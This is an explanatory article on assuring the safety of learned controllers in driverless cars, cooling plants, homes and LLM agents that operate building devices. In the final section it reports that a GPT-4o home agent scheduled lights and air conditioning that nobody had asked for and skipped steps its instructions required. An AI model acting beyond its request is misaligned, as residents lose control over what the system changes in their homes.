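# Safety assurance of AI systems that control buildings and vehicles from learned perception

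## How a system turns sensor readings into physical action, and what safety assurance is

Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, and opening that evidence to challenge. Engineers have long done this for brakes, boilers and aircraft. It is harder when the system contains a machine-learning model, because the model's rules for mapping inputs to outputs were fitted to examples by an algorithm instead of written by a person. Such models now run cooling plants, check camera feeds for weapons and drive cars without a human driver. Many of them do learned perception, which means turning sensor readings such as camera images into a description of the surroundings, for instance "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, moving left". Others start from readings that already have a plain meaning, such as a water temperature, and predict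 the effects of a command.

### The control loop in a car and in a cooling plant

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. A slightly finer division is sensing, perception, prediction, planning and actuation. Actuation is the movement of brakes, valves or pumps. The sensors then measure the surroundings that the system has just changed, and the loop repeats.

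An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. Suppose an ADS is driving a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. Cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, record the scene. A LiDAR detector like those in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) takes one cloud of points at a time and outputs a three-dimensional box around each object it recognises. The system then predicts the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, the planner picks a course and speed, and low-level controllers convert the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

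The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, defines time to collision for a crossing as the distance to the other party's line of movement divided by the car's speed. Here that is 40 metres ÷ 13.9 metres per second, or 2.9 seconds. If the computers and brakes need half a second to respond and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it travels about 7 metres before braking begins and 14 more before it stops, 19 metres short of the pedestrian's line of movement. If the detector fails to detect the pedestrian for the first 1.5 seconds, the car reaches that line at about 17 km/h.

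A cooling plant goes through the same stages more slowly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested on plants that chill water for large buildings. Every five minutes the system takes in 50 values, including temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. It needs little perception, since a thermometer reading can be used directly. The main stage is prediction, in which a group of neural networks estimates how much energy the plant would use under a candidate command and whether any of 24 monitored quantities would leave its permitted range. A command consists of 12 numbers and switches, most of them setpoints, the target values that a supervisory controller gives to lower-level equipment. The planner generates about 100,000 candidates within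 fixed limits, discards those with a predicted violation, and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. All this has to finish within a minute. The building management system (BMS), the computers, sensors and controllers that run the building's equipment, then checks the command against its own safety rules and may change it before any pump or chiller responds.

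The European Commission's 2022 text put steering corrections and emergency braking on a scale of milliseconds, and lane choice and overtaking on a scale of seconds. A March 2026 amendment describes the tasks without giving time scales. Five minutes is much longer, and leaves time for the building management system (BMS) or a human operator to check the decision.

The two systems also differ in what happens if the learned controller stops. Each chiller has its own controller, which keeps working toward a target temperature, and the plant still has the rule-based program that ran it before. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned agent returns control to that program whenever it can find no safe action. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the same arrangement at Google's data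 centres, where operators could leave AI control at any moment and the software smoothed the transfer to avoid sudden changes. Such a substitute for normal operation is called a fallback, and in a building it is usually a controller that has been in use for years.

A driverless car has no older automatic driver to hand over to. If its computers stop responding at 50 km/h, it travels another 14 metres every second, and if it stops where it is, it may be on a level crossing. Its fallback therefore has to keep driving, at least for a while, to reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance for new UN rules, which gives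 as examples a car at rest in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot, with the parking brake on. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), from a European taxonomy of automated-driving terms, treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system may have one without the other.

### Faults and insufficiencies

A cracked camera lens and glare from a low sun can leave the same gap in a car's perception of the road, but engineers treat them as separate problems because they have different remedies.

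The cracked lens is a fault, an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that calculates air temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Functional safety is protection against harm from faults, and its tools include self-tests, spare components and repair. For example, a car detects a failed camera, switches to a second one and pulls over.

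A camera dazzled by glare still works as built, so replacing it with another of the same model would not help. This kind of limitation is called an insufficiency, and protection against harm from insufficiencies is called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). One such protection is for a car to slow down when glare shortens the range at which it can recognise people. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) also counts foreseeable misuse by drivers as a SOTIF hazard.

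A functional insufficiency can come from a gap in the specification rather than from a sensor. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car passing a row of parked vehicles with a pedestrian hidden behind one of them. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict the movement of someone it cannot see. It arises because nobody specified in the car's model of the world that hidden areas exist and may contain people. The triggering condition, which turns this gap into a hazard, is the presence of a pedestrian in the hidden area. The remedy, which spare hardware could not provide, is to add hidden areas to the specification and require suitable driving near them.

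Cooling plants show both faults and insufficiencies. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors gradually drifted out of calibration, which is a fault. When technicians recalibrated them, the readings jumped, and the model received values unlike its training data. The team also found an insufficiency that arose with every part working properly. The old rule-based program had held many settings constant, so the historical records contained almost no information about their effects, and the model's predictions often did not depend on them. The model's average error was still low, but its predictions would have been a poor guide to which command to send.

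### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

A detector typically gives each candidate object a score, and candidates that score above a threshold count as detections. A false positive is a detection that doesn't correspond to a real object. A false negative is a real object that the detector misses. Suppose a detector gives four pedestrians in a street scene scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. The pedestrian with the lowest score is wearing dark clothes at dusk. The detector also gives 0.70 to a poster of a runner, 0.50 to a post box, and 0.20 and 0.10 to two bushes.

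| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 2 |

No setting eliminates both missed people and false alarms, because the detector scores the poster higher than two of the people. Eliminating both requires a better detector, another sensor or more time to look. A false alarm in a car can also be dangerous, because the car may brake hard for a poster when a lorry is close behind.

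The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. As *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* points out, a detector can meet a performance target by rejecting its uncertain detections. At the threshold of 0.80 in the table, all the remaining detections are correct, but the car no longer detects two people. Anyone reading a claim of high accuracy needs to know what happened to the rejected cases.

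The cooling system has a similar threshold. It keeps a candidate command only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the predicted value of a quantity such as water temperature, σ is the spread of the networks' predictions, u is the upper limit and α sets the degree of caution. With a limit of 48°F, a prediction of 47°F and a spread of 0.6°F, the system keeps the command at α = 1 (47.6°F) and rejects it at α = 2 (48.2°F). Setting α too high wastes some electricity, and setting it too low lets the water get too warm. Both are less serious than a collision, so a plant operator can find a good α by trial and error.

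### Why learned perception has no full specification

In ordinary software assurance, engineers specify what a component must do for every input, break that specification into smaller ones, and check each piece of code against its own. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that they can do this. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Developers use learning for this task because they cannot write the rule. Defining a pedestrian as upright and on two legs, for example, would include a shop mannequin and exclude a wheelchair user, a child in a pushchair and a man bending to tie his shoe.

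*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that training data cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set covers only its own members. Success on the training set does not verify the model either, since the model was fitted to those examples. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that, as a result, about 40% of the standard's software safety methods do not apply to machine-learning models. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that engineers cannot fully verify what they cannot fully specify, so perception testing remains incomplete in general.

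Partial specifications are still useful. Salay and colleagues suggest discarding any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet. They also note that engineers can specify the data in detail even where they cannot specify the concept. Luo and colleagues wrote tests of the form "if the chilled-water setpoint moves by half a degree, predicted energy use should change by about this much", which caught the model whose predictions did not depend on its settings. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need supplements where perception and decisions are learned. Standards bodies have begun to write some of these supplements, but *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) finds that the car industry still lacks standardised procedures for arguing that AI-based perception is safe.

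Without a full specification, safety assurance depends heavily on testing, which is weakest in the situations where errors are most common. A model trained on daytime images, for example, may do badly at night. Hodge and colleagues use road signs to show how such gaps relate to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (places, speeds, weather, hours) in which a system is approved to operate. A car built for Europe is not expected to read a Chinese sign, which is outside its ODD, but it may also fail to read a rare European sign inside its ODD because the model may not have learned the sign from a handful of training images. Dangerous situations are also under-represented because collecting data on them can be dangerous. Filling these gaps by driving more test kilometres is slow. *Connected Dependability Cage* cites an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving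 may take upwards of 6.62 billion kilometres.

*When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models that combine vision, language and action, found no single noise level that marked the limit of acceptable behaviour in every scenario. It also found that mean error concealed how severe the failures were. It proposes that an operational design domain (ODD) should state, for each scenario, the noise level at which failures begin and the spread of their severity beyond that level.

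Retraining adjusts many of a model's internal numbers at once, so its behaviour can change on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update. In ordinary software, by contrast, a reviewer can often trace what else depends on a corrected function. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as the number of such inputs divided by the number tested. Suppose an old detector is right on 950 of 1,000 images and its successor on 960. The successor may have corrected 35 errors and introduced 25, a negative flip rate of 2.5%. If most of those 25 images show children in raincoats, the new detector is worse near a school in the rain, despite its higher overall accuracy. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the obvious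 procedure, retraining on the old and new data together, produces many negative flips. Reducing them was still the subject of *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

The cooling system retrained its model every day. This was tolerable because the system had a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits outside the learned model that its commands could not cross. Salay and colleagues propose safety envelopes for cars too, but there the limits are harder to check. A limit on water temperature can be checked with one thermometer, whereas checking that a car keeps clear of people requires knowing where they are, which depends at least in part on perception.

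### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether a system that meets them is right for its real use. For automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed at 30 km/h, and the operational design domain (ODD) consists of parking areas. To verify collision avoidance, testers put the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The car must stop before reaching the object and drive on once they remove it.

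The manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object, which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A car could therefore pass every such test with an object the size of a ten-year-old. Validation must determine whether that size is small enough for a garage where toddlers climb out of cars. Requirements for buildings can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues found that the learned controller and the old rules both broke certain limits, and that those limits were too tight. They discovered this only through operation in a real plant.

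Hodge and colleagues want a learned component to be verified on data kept separate from its training data, by testers who are independent of the developers. The results then go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* says the argument needs structure because the evidence is varied, with some of it about the development process and some about the product. A safety case for the parking car might contain the claim that the car will not injure anyone in a particular garage, supported by the ramp tests, the speed cap, records of how the detector performs in dim light, and an analysis of what happens when a sensor fails. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports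 that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and that the rules build on this approach.

The safety argument holds only as long as its assumptions do. If the garage's owner opens a nursery on the second floor, the car and its test results don't change, but the pedestrians now include children, who are smaller and less predictable than adults. The European Commission requires a process for assessing planned changes of this kind. Hodge and colleagues want the system to keep checking during operation that it meets its requirements, and to log every violation that would invalidate the safety case.

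## Learned control of heating and cooling

### From advice to direct control at Google

Google began using machine learning to help run its data centres in about 2014. Two years later DeepMind announced that a system it had built with Google's data-centre team had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The system learned from data recorded by thousands of sensors. One group of neural networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total energy use divided by that of its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid actions likely to break an operating limit. The system recommended actions, which human operators vetted and carried out.

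Cooling is only part of a data centre's overhead, so the 40% cut in cooling energy reduced total overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. For example, a PUE of 1.20 would fall to 1.17. The published evidence was a graph of one typical day at a live data centre that marked when the engineers turned the recommendations on and off.

The operators told DeepMind that following the recommendations took too much effort, and in 2018 Gamble and Gao described a version that sent commands straight to the plant. They list eight safeguards. Before sending a command, the software discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits written by the operators. The data centre's control system then checks the command against its own limits. While the controller runs, software watches for violations, and the cloud and the site communicate constantly. If a violation occurs, the plant moves smoothly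 to a neutral state, with the old rules as a backup. A human can override the controller at any time.

The on-site check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the cloud software, so a bug in the cloud cannot by itself push a setpoint past the site's limits. Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often any of the eight safeguards was used.

DeepMind and Google report that cooling efficiency was 12% better at launch than before AI control, and about 30% better nine months later, as the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. They deliberately kept the controller within narrow limits, which reduced the savings. Because the comparison is with earlier performance, the improvement may also include effects of weather, load or other changes to the plants.

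### Reinforcement learning and model predictive control

Gamble and Gao do not name their algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the data-centre work as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control, a closely related method.

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from a reward, a number it receives after each action. Its policy is the rule that turns current readings into an action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. If the reward is minus the energy use in kWh, an action that uses 40 kWh receives a reward of −40 and one that uses 35 kWh receives −35. The controller learns which actions are good partly by trying them, and a bad trial in an occupied building can leave a room cold.

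Model predictive control starts from a mathematical model of the building. At each step it searches for the sequence of actions, say 24 hourly heating levels, with the lowest predicted cost over the coming day. It carries out only the first action, then takes new readings an hour later and uses them to plan the next 24 hours. This replanning makes up for small errors in the forecast, but an engineer usually has to build and tune a model for each building.

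Many real controllers combine reinforcement learning with model-predictive control. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor with a model learned from data, and they describe the work as reinforcement learning despite the title. Luo and colleagues, whose cooling controller appeared in the previous section, also call their method reinforcement learning and say its core resembles the 2018 algorithm. Their controller predicts the results of many candidate actions and picks one, much as a predictive controller does.

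Whether the model keeps changing after installation matters more for safety than the label does, because each retraining can make earlier test results out of date.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their controller at a university plant that cools several campus buildings and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use in each five-minute step, and the networks predicted results over the next 15 minutes. That is long enough to capture a change in water flow, which takes effect within about five minutes, but too short for decisions about starting or stopping a chiller, which the plant could do no more than once every two hours. The team therefore removed the number of running chillers from the learned model's control and set it with hand-written rules.

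In about 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, the controller chose an action with promising but uncertain results. These experiments were necessary because the old program's records covered so few settings. Each experimental action had to stay within the same limits as any other.

Fifty-nine of the limits applied to commands, such as a range of 40 to 52°F for a chiller's setpoint. The software could guarantee these because it never issued a command outside them. The other 24 applied to future sensor readings, and the controller could keep readings within them only as far as its predictions were right.

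Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. One temperature limit became a nested formula containing six other values. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and ruled out every action. Control then returned to the rule-based program, as it did when the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. Either DeepMind or Trane could switch the learned controller off at any time, but only Trane could switch it back on.

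For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based program ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. Luo and colleagues show how often readings broke their limits in one trial, and the rate was about the same under both controllers.

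These savings are smaller than those in the data centres, but the comparison is stricter because both controllers ran in the same season and the rule-based program had just been tuned. The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run close to their maximum and the controller has few options.

The team could not measure how much each of its precautions contributed, because it had no time to run the plant without each one in turn. A safety case that relied on the uncertainty estimates, for example, would need separate evidence that they work.

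### What a safety envelope catches and misses

Suppose a server room has to stay below 27°C, and the controller allows an action only if the predicted temperature plus two standard deviations is under that limit. An action with a predicted temperature of 24.0°C passes if the standard deviation is 0.8°C (25.6°C) and fails if it is 1.8°C (27.6°C). Luo and colleagues used one standard deviation, which would allow both actions.

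The 27°C limit is fixed, but the check relies on the learned model's predictions, so this envelope is only partly independent of the model. The standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree, and they can agree and still be wrong. Luo and colleagues' ten networks shared one design and one set of training data, and differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they received the data. If the records contain no hot day with a broken fan, all ten might predict about 24°C, with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, and the action would pass the check while the room heated to 29°C. The check also ignores anything that happens after the period the model predicts.

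A faulty sensor causes a different problem. If the room's thermometer reads 2°C low, the action that passed with an upper estimate of 25.6°C should have had an upper estimate of 27.6°C. Monitoring the room afterwards won't reveal the mistake if it uses the same thermometer.

Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose internal sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The limit of 45°F applied to the main sensor, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to 45°F. The team lists this among the improvements that the controller discovered, which is correct if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was accurate instead, the water was at 47°F, and the controller had learned to break the limit in a way that no check on the main sensor would detect.

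Only something that does not share such errors can protect against them, such as a second thermometer or a hard limit on the command. Known physical relationships also help. When only one chiller is running, its outlet and the main pipe carry the same water, so their sensors should give nearly the same reading. Luo and colleagues found the drift by plotting one sensor's readings against the other's.

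### A month in an occupied house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran both methods in the same occupied 1920s house in Indiana, which has a heat pump with electric backup heating. Both controllers read the indoor temperature and the heating power, used a weather forecast to plan 24 hours ahead in hourly steps, and sent a setpoint to the thermostat. The occupants wanted 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C for the rest of the day.

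The predictive controller ran in February and March 2023, and the team switched between it and the ordinary thermostat that winter. The reinforcement learning controller ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. After the team removed incomplete days, 23 days remained for each controller and 65 for the ordinary thermostat. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
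|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Energy saving, adjusted for the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The second row removes the savings from keeping the house colder, which account for more than half of the reinforcement learning controller's savings. Neither row shows a statistically significant difference between the two controllers. The reinforcement learning trial took place two winters after the others and included no days with the ordinary thermostat, so other changes in the house or its use could have affected the result. Practitioners usually accept up to 10% predicted dissatisfaction, and only the reinforcement learning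 controller exceeded that.

The controller's reward penalized discomfort heavily. One hour at one degree from the target cost $3, as much as 20 kWh of electricity at the formula's price of $0.15 per kWh. Even so, on a representative cold day the controller generally kept the house one to two degrees below the target. This was partly because a simpler internal cost function determined the heating level, and the reward was used only to adjust that function's weights, usually once a day. The weight on temperature started near zero, rose quickly on the first day and was still rising when the trial ended. The predictive controller, by contrast, recalculated its penalty for discomfort every 12 hours to keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10%.

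The occupants reported discomfort three times under reinforcement learning. The first report came on the second day, when indoor temperatures dropped. The other two came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that hour. These two reports are a small example of how a system can pass verification by meeting its specification but fail validation because its users are still uncomfortable.

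Mulayim and colleagues estimate that each additional house would need about nine days of an engineer's time for predictive control and six for reinforcement learning. At US rates, one day could cost more than $1,000, equivalent to several years of energy savings in a typical home. A commercial product would therefore have to install itself with almost no engineering per house, and engineers would have little time to check each installation by hand.

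### Imitation, simulation and the choice of baseline

A learning controller can avoid the worst mistakes of trial and error by first copying the controller it will replace, a method called behavioural cloning. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues did this in a real office (*Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, 2025). They trained a neural network on pairs of readings and actions from the existing rule-based controller until the network produced nearly the same actions. The network then took over the heating and kept learning from the results.

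The learned controller used 40% less energy than two rule-based controllers, and its total temperature violations over the trial were 43% and 13% lower than theirs. A conventional feedback controller, which adjusts the heating according to how far the room is from its target, kept the temperature better but used 45% more energy than the learned controller. The learned controller ran in the real office, while the comparison controllers ran in a digital twin, a computer model of the office, so any error in the model affects the 40% figure.

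Mulayim and colleagues also started from imitation. They found that records in which the setpoint hardly changes are easy to imitate but contain little information about how the house responds to a change. Luo and colleagues had met the same problem with the old program's records. Deliberately varying the temperature would produce better data for the model, but the records would no longer show the behaviour the controller was supposed to copy.

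The energy savings attributed to a learned controller depend on the baseline it is compared with. Guideline 36, from the engineering society ASHRAE, sets out rule-based control sequences for ventilation systems that serve many rooms. Savino, Razzano and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings*, cite simulations in which the guideline alone saved 31% of heating and cooling energy compared with conventional rules. A study that uses conventional rules as its baseline may therefore credit learning with savings that better rules would also have produced. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which a learned controller that chose setpoints had no clear advantage over the guideline.

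Savino and colleagues' own controllers operate the central fan, dampers and valves directly. They used up to 17% less energy than control based on the guideline and managed temperature and carbon dioxide better. These results come from a simulation, although the paper's title uses the word "deploying". The team modelled four classrooms and a corridor at the Politecnico di Torino, a university in Turin, but replaced the real building's five rooftop units with a central air-handling unit. Direct control also removes a layer of protection. In the Google and Trane systems, conventional controllers stood between the learned model and the machinery. Here they remain only in the boxes that regulate each room's air.

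In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues trained two learning algorithms in the Smart Buildings Control Suite, an open-source simulator calibrated with data from a real office building. They trained the algorithms on two weeks of July weather and tested them on two-week periods beginning in August, September, October and November. Both scored better than the building's fixed schedule in every period. Goldfeder and colleagues note that the results depend on how faithfully the simulator represents the building and have not yet been confirmed in real buildings.

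Luo and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2022 and found that most studies had tested their controllers only in simulation. The exceptions they named covered one office room, one office floor, and the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. Commercial buildings have since had more trials. In homes, Mulayim and colleagues knew of 43 days of peer-reviewed field experiments with reinforcement learning before their own, 30 of them from a single study. Such short trials provide little evidence of how controllers perform over a whole year of weather or as sensors and equipment age.

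### Turning a policy into rules that engineers can check

A neural network's policy is hard to inspect because it has no separate rules to read. One solution is to use the network to produce a simpler policy and install that instead.

Goldfeder and colleagues recorded a trained controller's actions over two weeks, averaged them over blocks of time and ran the result as a fixed schedule, which an operator can read before it takes effect. Blocks of up to eight hours lost little performance, because buildings warm and cool slowly. Even a schedule with one setting per week beat the building's existing schedule, which suggests that the existing schedule was poor. The test favored the schedules because each ran in the same weather it was derived from, whereas a real operator would have to rely on a forecast.

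A decision tree can respond to changing conditions and still be inspected. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, began with a controller that searched for good setpoints partly at random. Under identical conditions, it had a more than 10% chance of choosing 15°C and the same was true of 22°C. They ran it many times on each of a set of typical situations, recorded its most frequent choice in each, and used a standard algorithm to fit a decision tree to those choices.

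The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the room is below 19°C and whether it is below 5°C outside. Each path ends in a leaf with one setpoint. There are infinitely many possible readings, but each one leads to a single leaf, so a program can check the whole policy by checking each leaf.

An and colleagues check two rules in this way. If the room is too warm, the setpoint must be below the room's temperature, and if the room is too cold, the setpoint must be above it. For example, a leaf might use a setpoint of 18°C whenever the room is below 19°C and the outdoor air is below 5°C. If the comfort range starts at 20°C, a room at 18.5°C is too cold, but a setpoint of 18°C would leave the heating off, so the leaf fails. The program then replaces the leaf's setpoint with the middle of the comfort range.

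The method was tested on a simulated five-zone building in January. The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves, and all passed. The tree for Tucson had 1,646 leaves, of which 88 broke the rule for cold rooms and needed correction. Compared with the building's default controller, the trees saved 149.6 kWh over the month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson. The leading earlier method saved 129.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 32.5 kWh in Tucson.

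The guarantee ensures that the controller commands a change in the right direction, but the room may still take too long to warm up or may overshoot. For rooms already in the comfort range, An and colleagues could only estimate how often the tree would keep them there: 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. Those estimates depend on the learned model of the building and cover one 15-minute step.

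They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many, but a 95% chance of staying in range at each step is less reassuring over a longer period. If the steps were independent, the chance of staying in range for an hour, or four 15-minute steps, would be 0.95⁴, about 81%. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A verified decision tree can also still give the wrong answer if the thermometer reading it receives is wrong.

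### What went wrong in operation

Many of the faults in the field trials began outside the learning algorithm. In the Indiana house, failures in outside software services or in the measurement system interrupted the reinforcement learning controller five times, for about seven days in total. Each interruption took half a day to two days of work to fix. Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where communication errors were a frequent cause of failure.

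Lost messages do more damage to a controller that learns as it runs than to a fixed one. Suppose a controller sends a command to raise the setpoint by two degrees, but the message is lost and the room stays cold. A fixed controller loses an hour of heating and tries again, but a learning controller may record that raising the setpoint did not warm the room and adjust its model to fit that false record. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using any result for training.

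At Luo and colleagues' two plants, some sensor readings were missing, stuck on one value, physically impossible, or in different units from the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these problems during operation, and the software filled short gaps with earlier readings. The team found other problems only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

A model can also go wrong without any obvious effect on performance. During the month in Indiana, the model's parameter for solar heating drifted below zero, so the model predicted that sunshine would cool the house. The controller still saved energy, so nobody could have found the error from the energy bill alone. Mulayim and colleagues noticed it because their model had only a few parameters, each with a physical meaning. The same mistake would be much harder to find if it were spread across thousands of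 weights in a neural network.

The team's final safeguard was a fixed rule that blocked any setpoint below 17°C, whatever the learned model chose. The rule limits only the temperature that the controller requests, so the house can still fall below 17°C if the heat pump fails or the thermostat loses power. Only a separate temperature alarm or a person in the house would detect this.

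## Language-model agents that operate building equipment

Each controller in the previous section does one job and works with numbers. Since about 2023, researchers have also connected buildings to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which read and write text. A language model cannot move a valve by itself. It becomes an agent when programmers give it tools, which are small functions that read a meter or change a device's state, and let the model's output determine which tool runs next.

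### From a request to a command

*Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) presents such an agent for homes, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before any conversation starts, the model receives a written profile of its role, the household, the meters and devices, and the electricity prices.

When a resident types "Set the living room light to a brightness level good for reading", the profile instructs the model to sort the request into one of six categories and then one of 24 subcategories, writing out its intermediate steps as text. The agent then calls one tool that lists the home's devices and their functions, another that reads the lamp's current state, and a third that changes it. In the trial, the agent raised the lamp from 50 to 75, although nobody had specified a brightness for reading, and then replied to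 the resident. A timer can also start the same loop by sending the latest sensor readings to the model and requesting the next setpoint.

Listing the devices first protects against commands to equipment that doesn't exist. When a resident asked for a kettle that was offline, the agent reported the fault and suggested checking the network. Another test request was to turn off the TV when the room was empty, in homes that had no TV. In one Texas house, the agent scheduled the living-room lights and air conditioning instead, which He and Jazizadeh praise as adaptability, although nobody had asked for it.

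### How it differs from a numerical controller

The home agent could answer questions about tariffs, draw charts and diagnose a kettle, none of which Luo and colleagues' cooling controller could do. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and concludes that language models help most in making sense of manuals, maintenance logs and cryptic sensor names. It still favours conventional methods for fast control and short-range forecasting.

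The wider competence makes the output less predictable. He and Jazizadeh asked the agent five questions about next month's energy in each of four houses, without prescribing a method. The 20 answers used four different forecasting techniques, split ten, six, two and two. The agent also carried out the sorting step in only about 60% of its responses, and in 13% of those about stored preferences, although its instructions required it every time. Skipping that step did little harm, but a developer might put a safety limit such as "never set the heating below 17°C" in the same instructions, and the agent might skip that too. Neubauer and colleagues likewise conclude that prompts alone cannot enforce limits on comfort or equipment.

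Language models are also slow. The home agent took 23 seconds on average to respond. One framework for controlling chillers took about two seconds per step, which is fast enough to decide which chillers to run but too slow for control loops that act several times a second.

Testing is also harder because there is no fixed objective. Luo and colleagues could score their controller on energy use and count how often it broke a limit. A request such as "make it comfortable but don't waste money" has no agreed score, so testers have to write sample requests, decide what a good response would be and count the successes. Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. An agent that fails with probability p on each independent request gets through n requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this falls below 5% when n reaches about 3,000, so a tester would need about 3,000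 representative requests in a row without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a thousand.

The count starts again when the model changes. Operators of a cooling plant know when they retrain their controller, but most of the systems in the review depend on models that outside companies host, and Neubauer and colleagues warn that these providers update their models without notice.

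### 480 requests in four simulated homes

He and Jazizadeh tested their agent with 120 requests for each of four homes, two in Texas and two in New York. They used one month of real energy records from each home but simulated the devices, so a command to turn on a lamp changed an entry in a file. A correct response scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

| Type of request | Trials | Accuracy | Average response time |
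|---|---|---|---|
| General information and support | 60 | 98% | 13 s |
| Stored preferences | 60 | 97% | 12 s |
| Device status and control | 100 | 86% | 19 s |
| Energy analysis | 100 | 77% | 27 s |
| Scheduling and automation | 80 | 74% | 14 s |
| Energy costs | 80 | 49% | 49 s |

Two responses that took over 600 seconds inflate the last average, which is 34 seconds without them. Overall accuracy was 79%.

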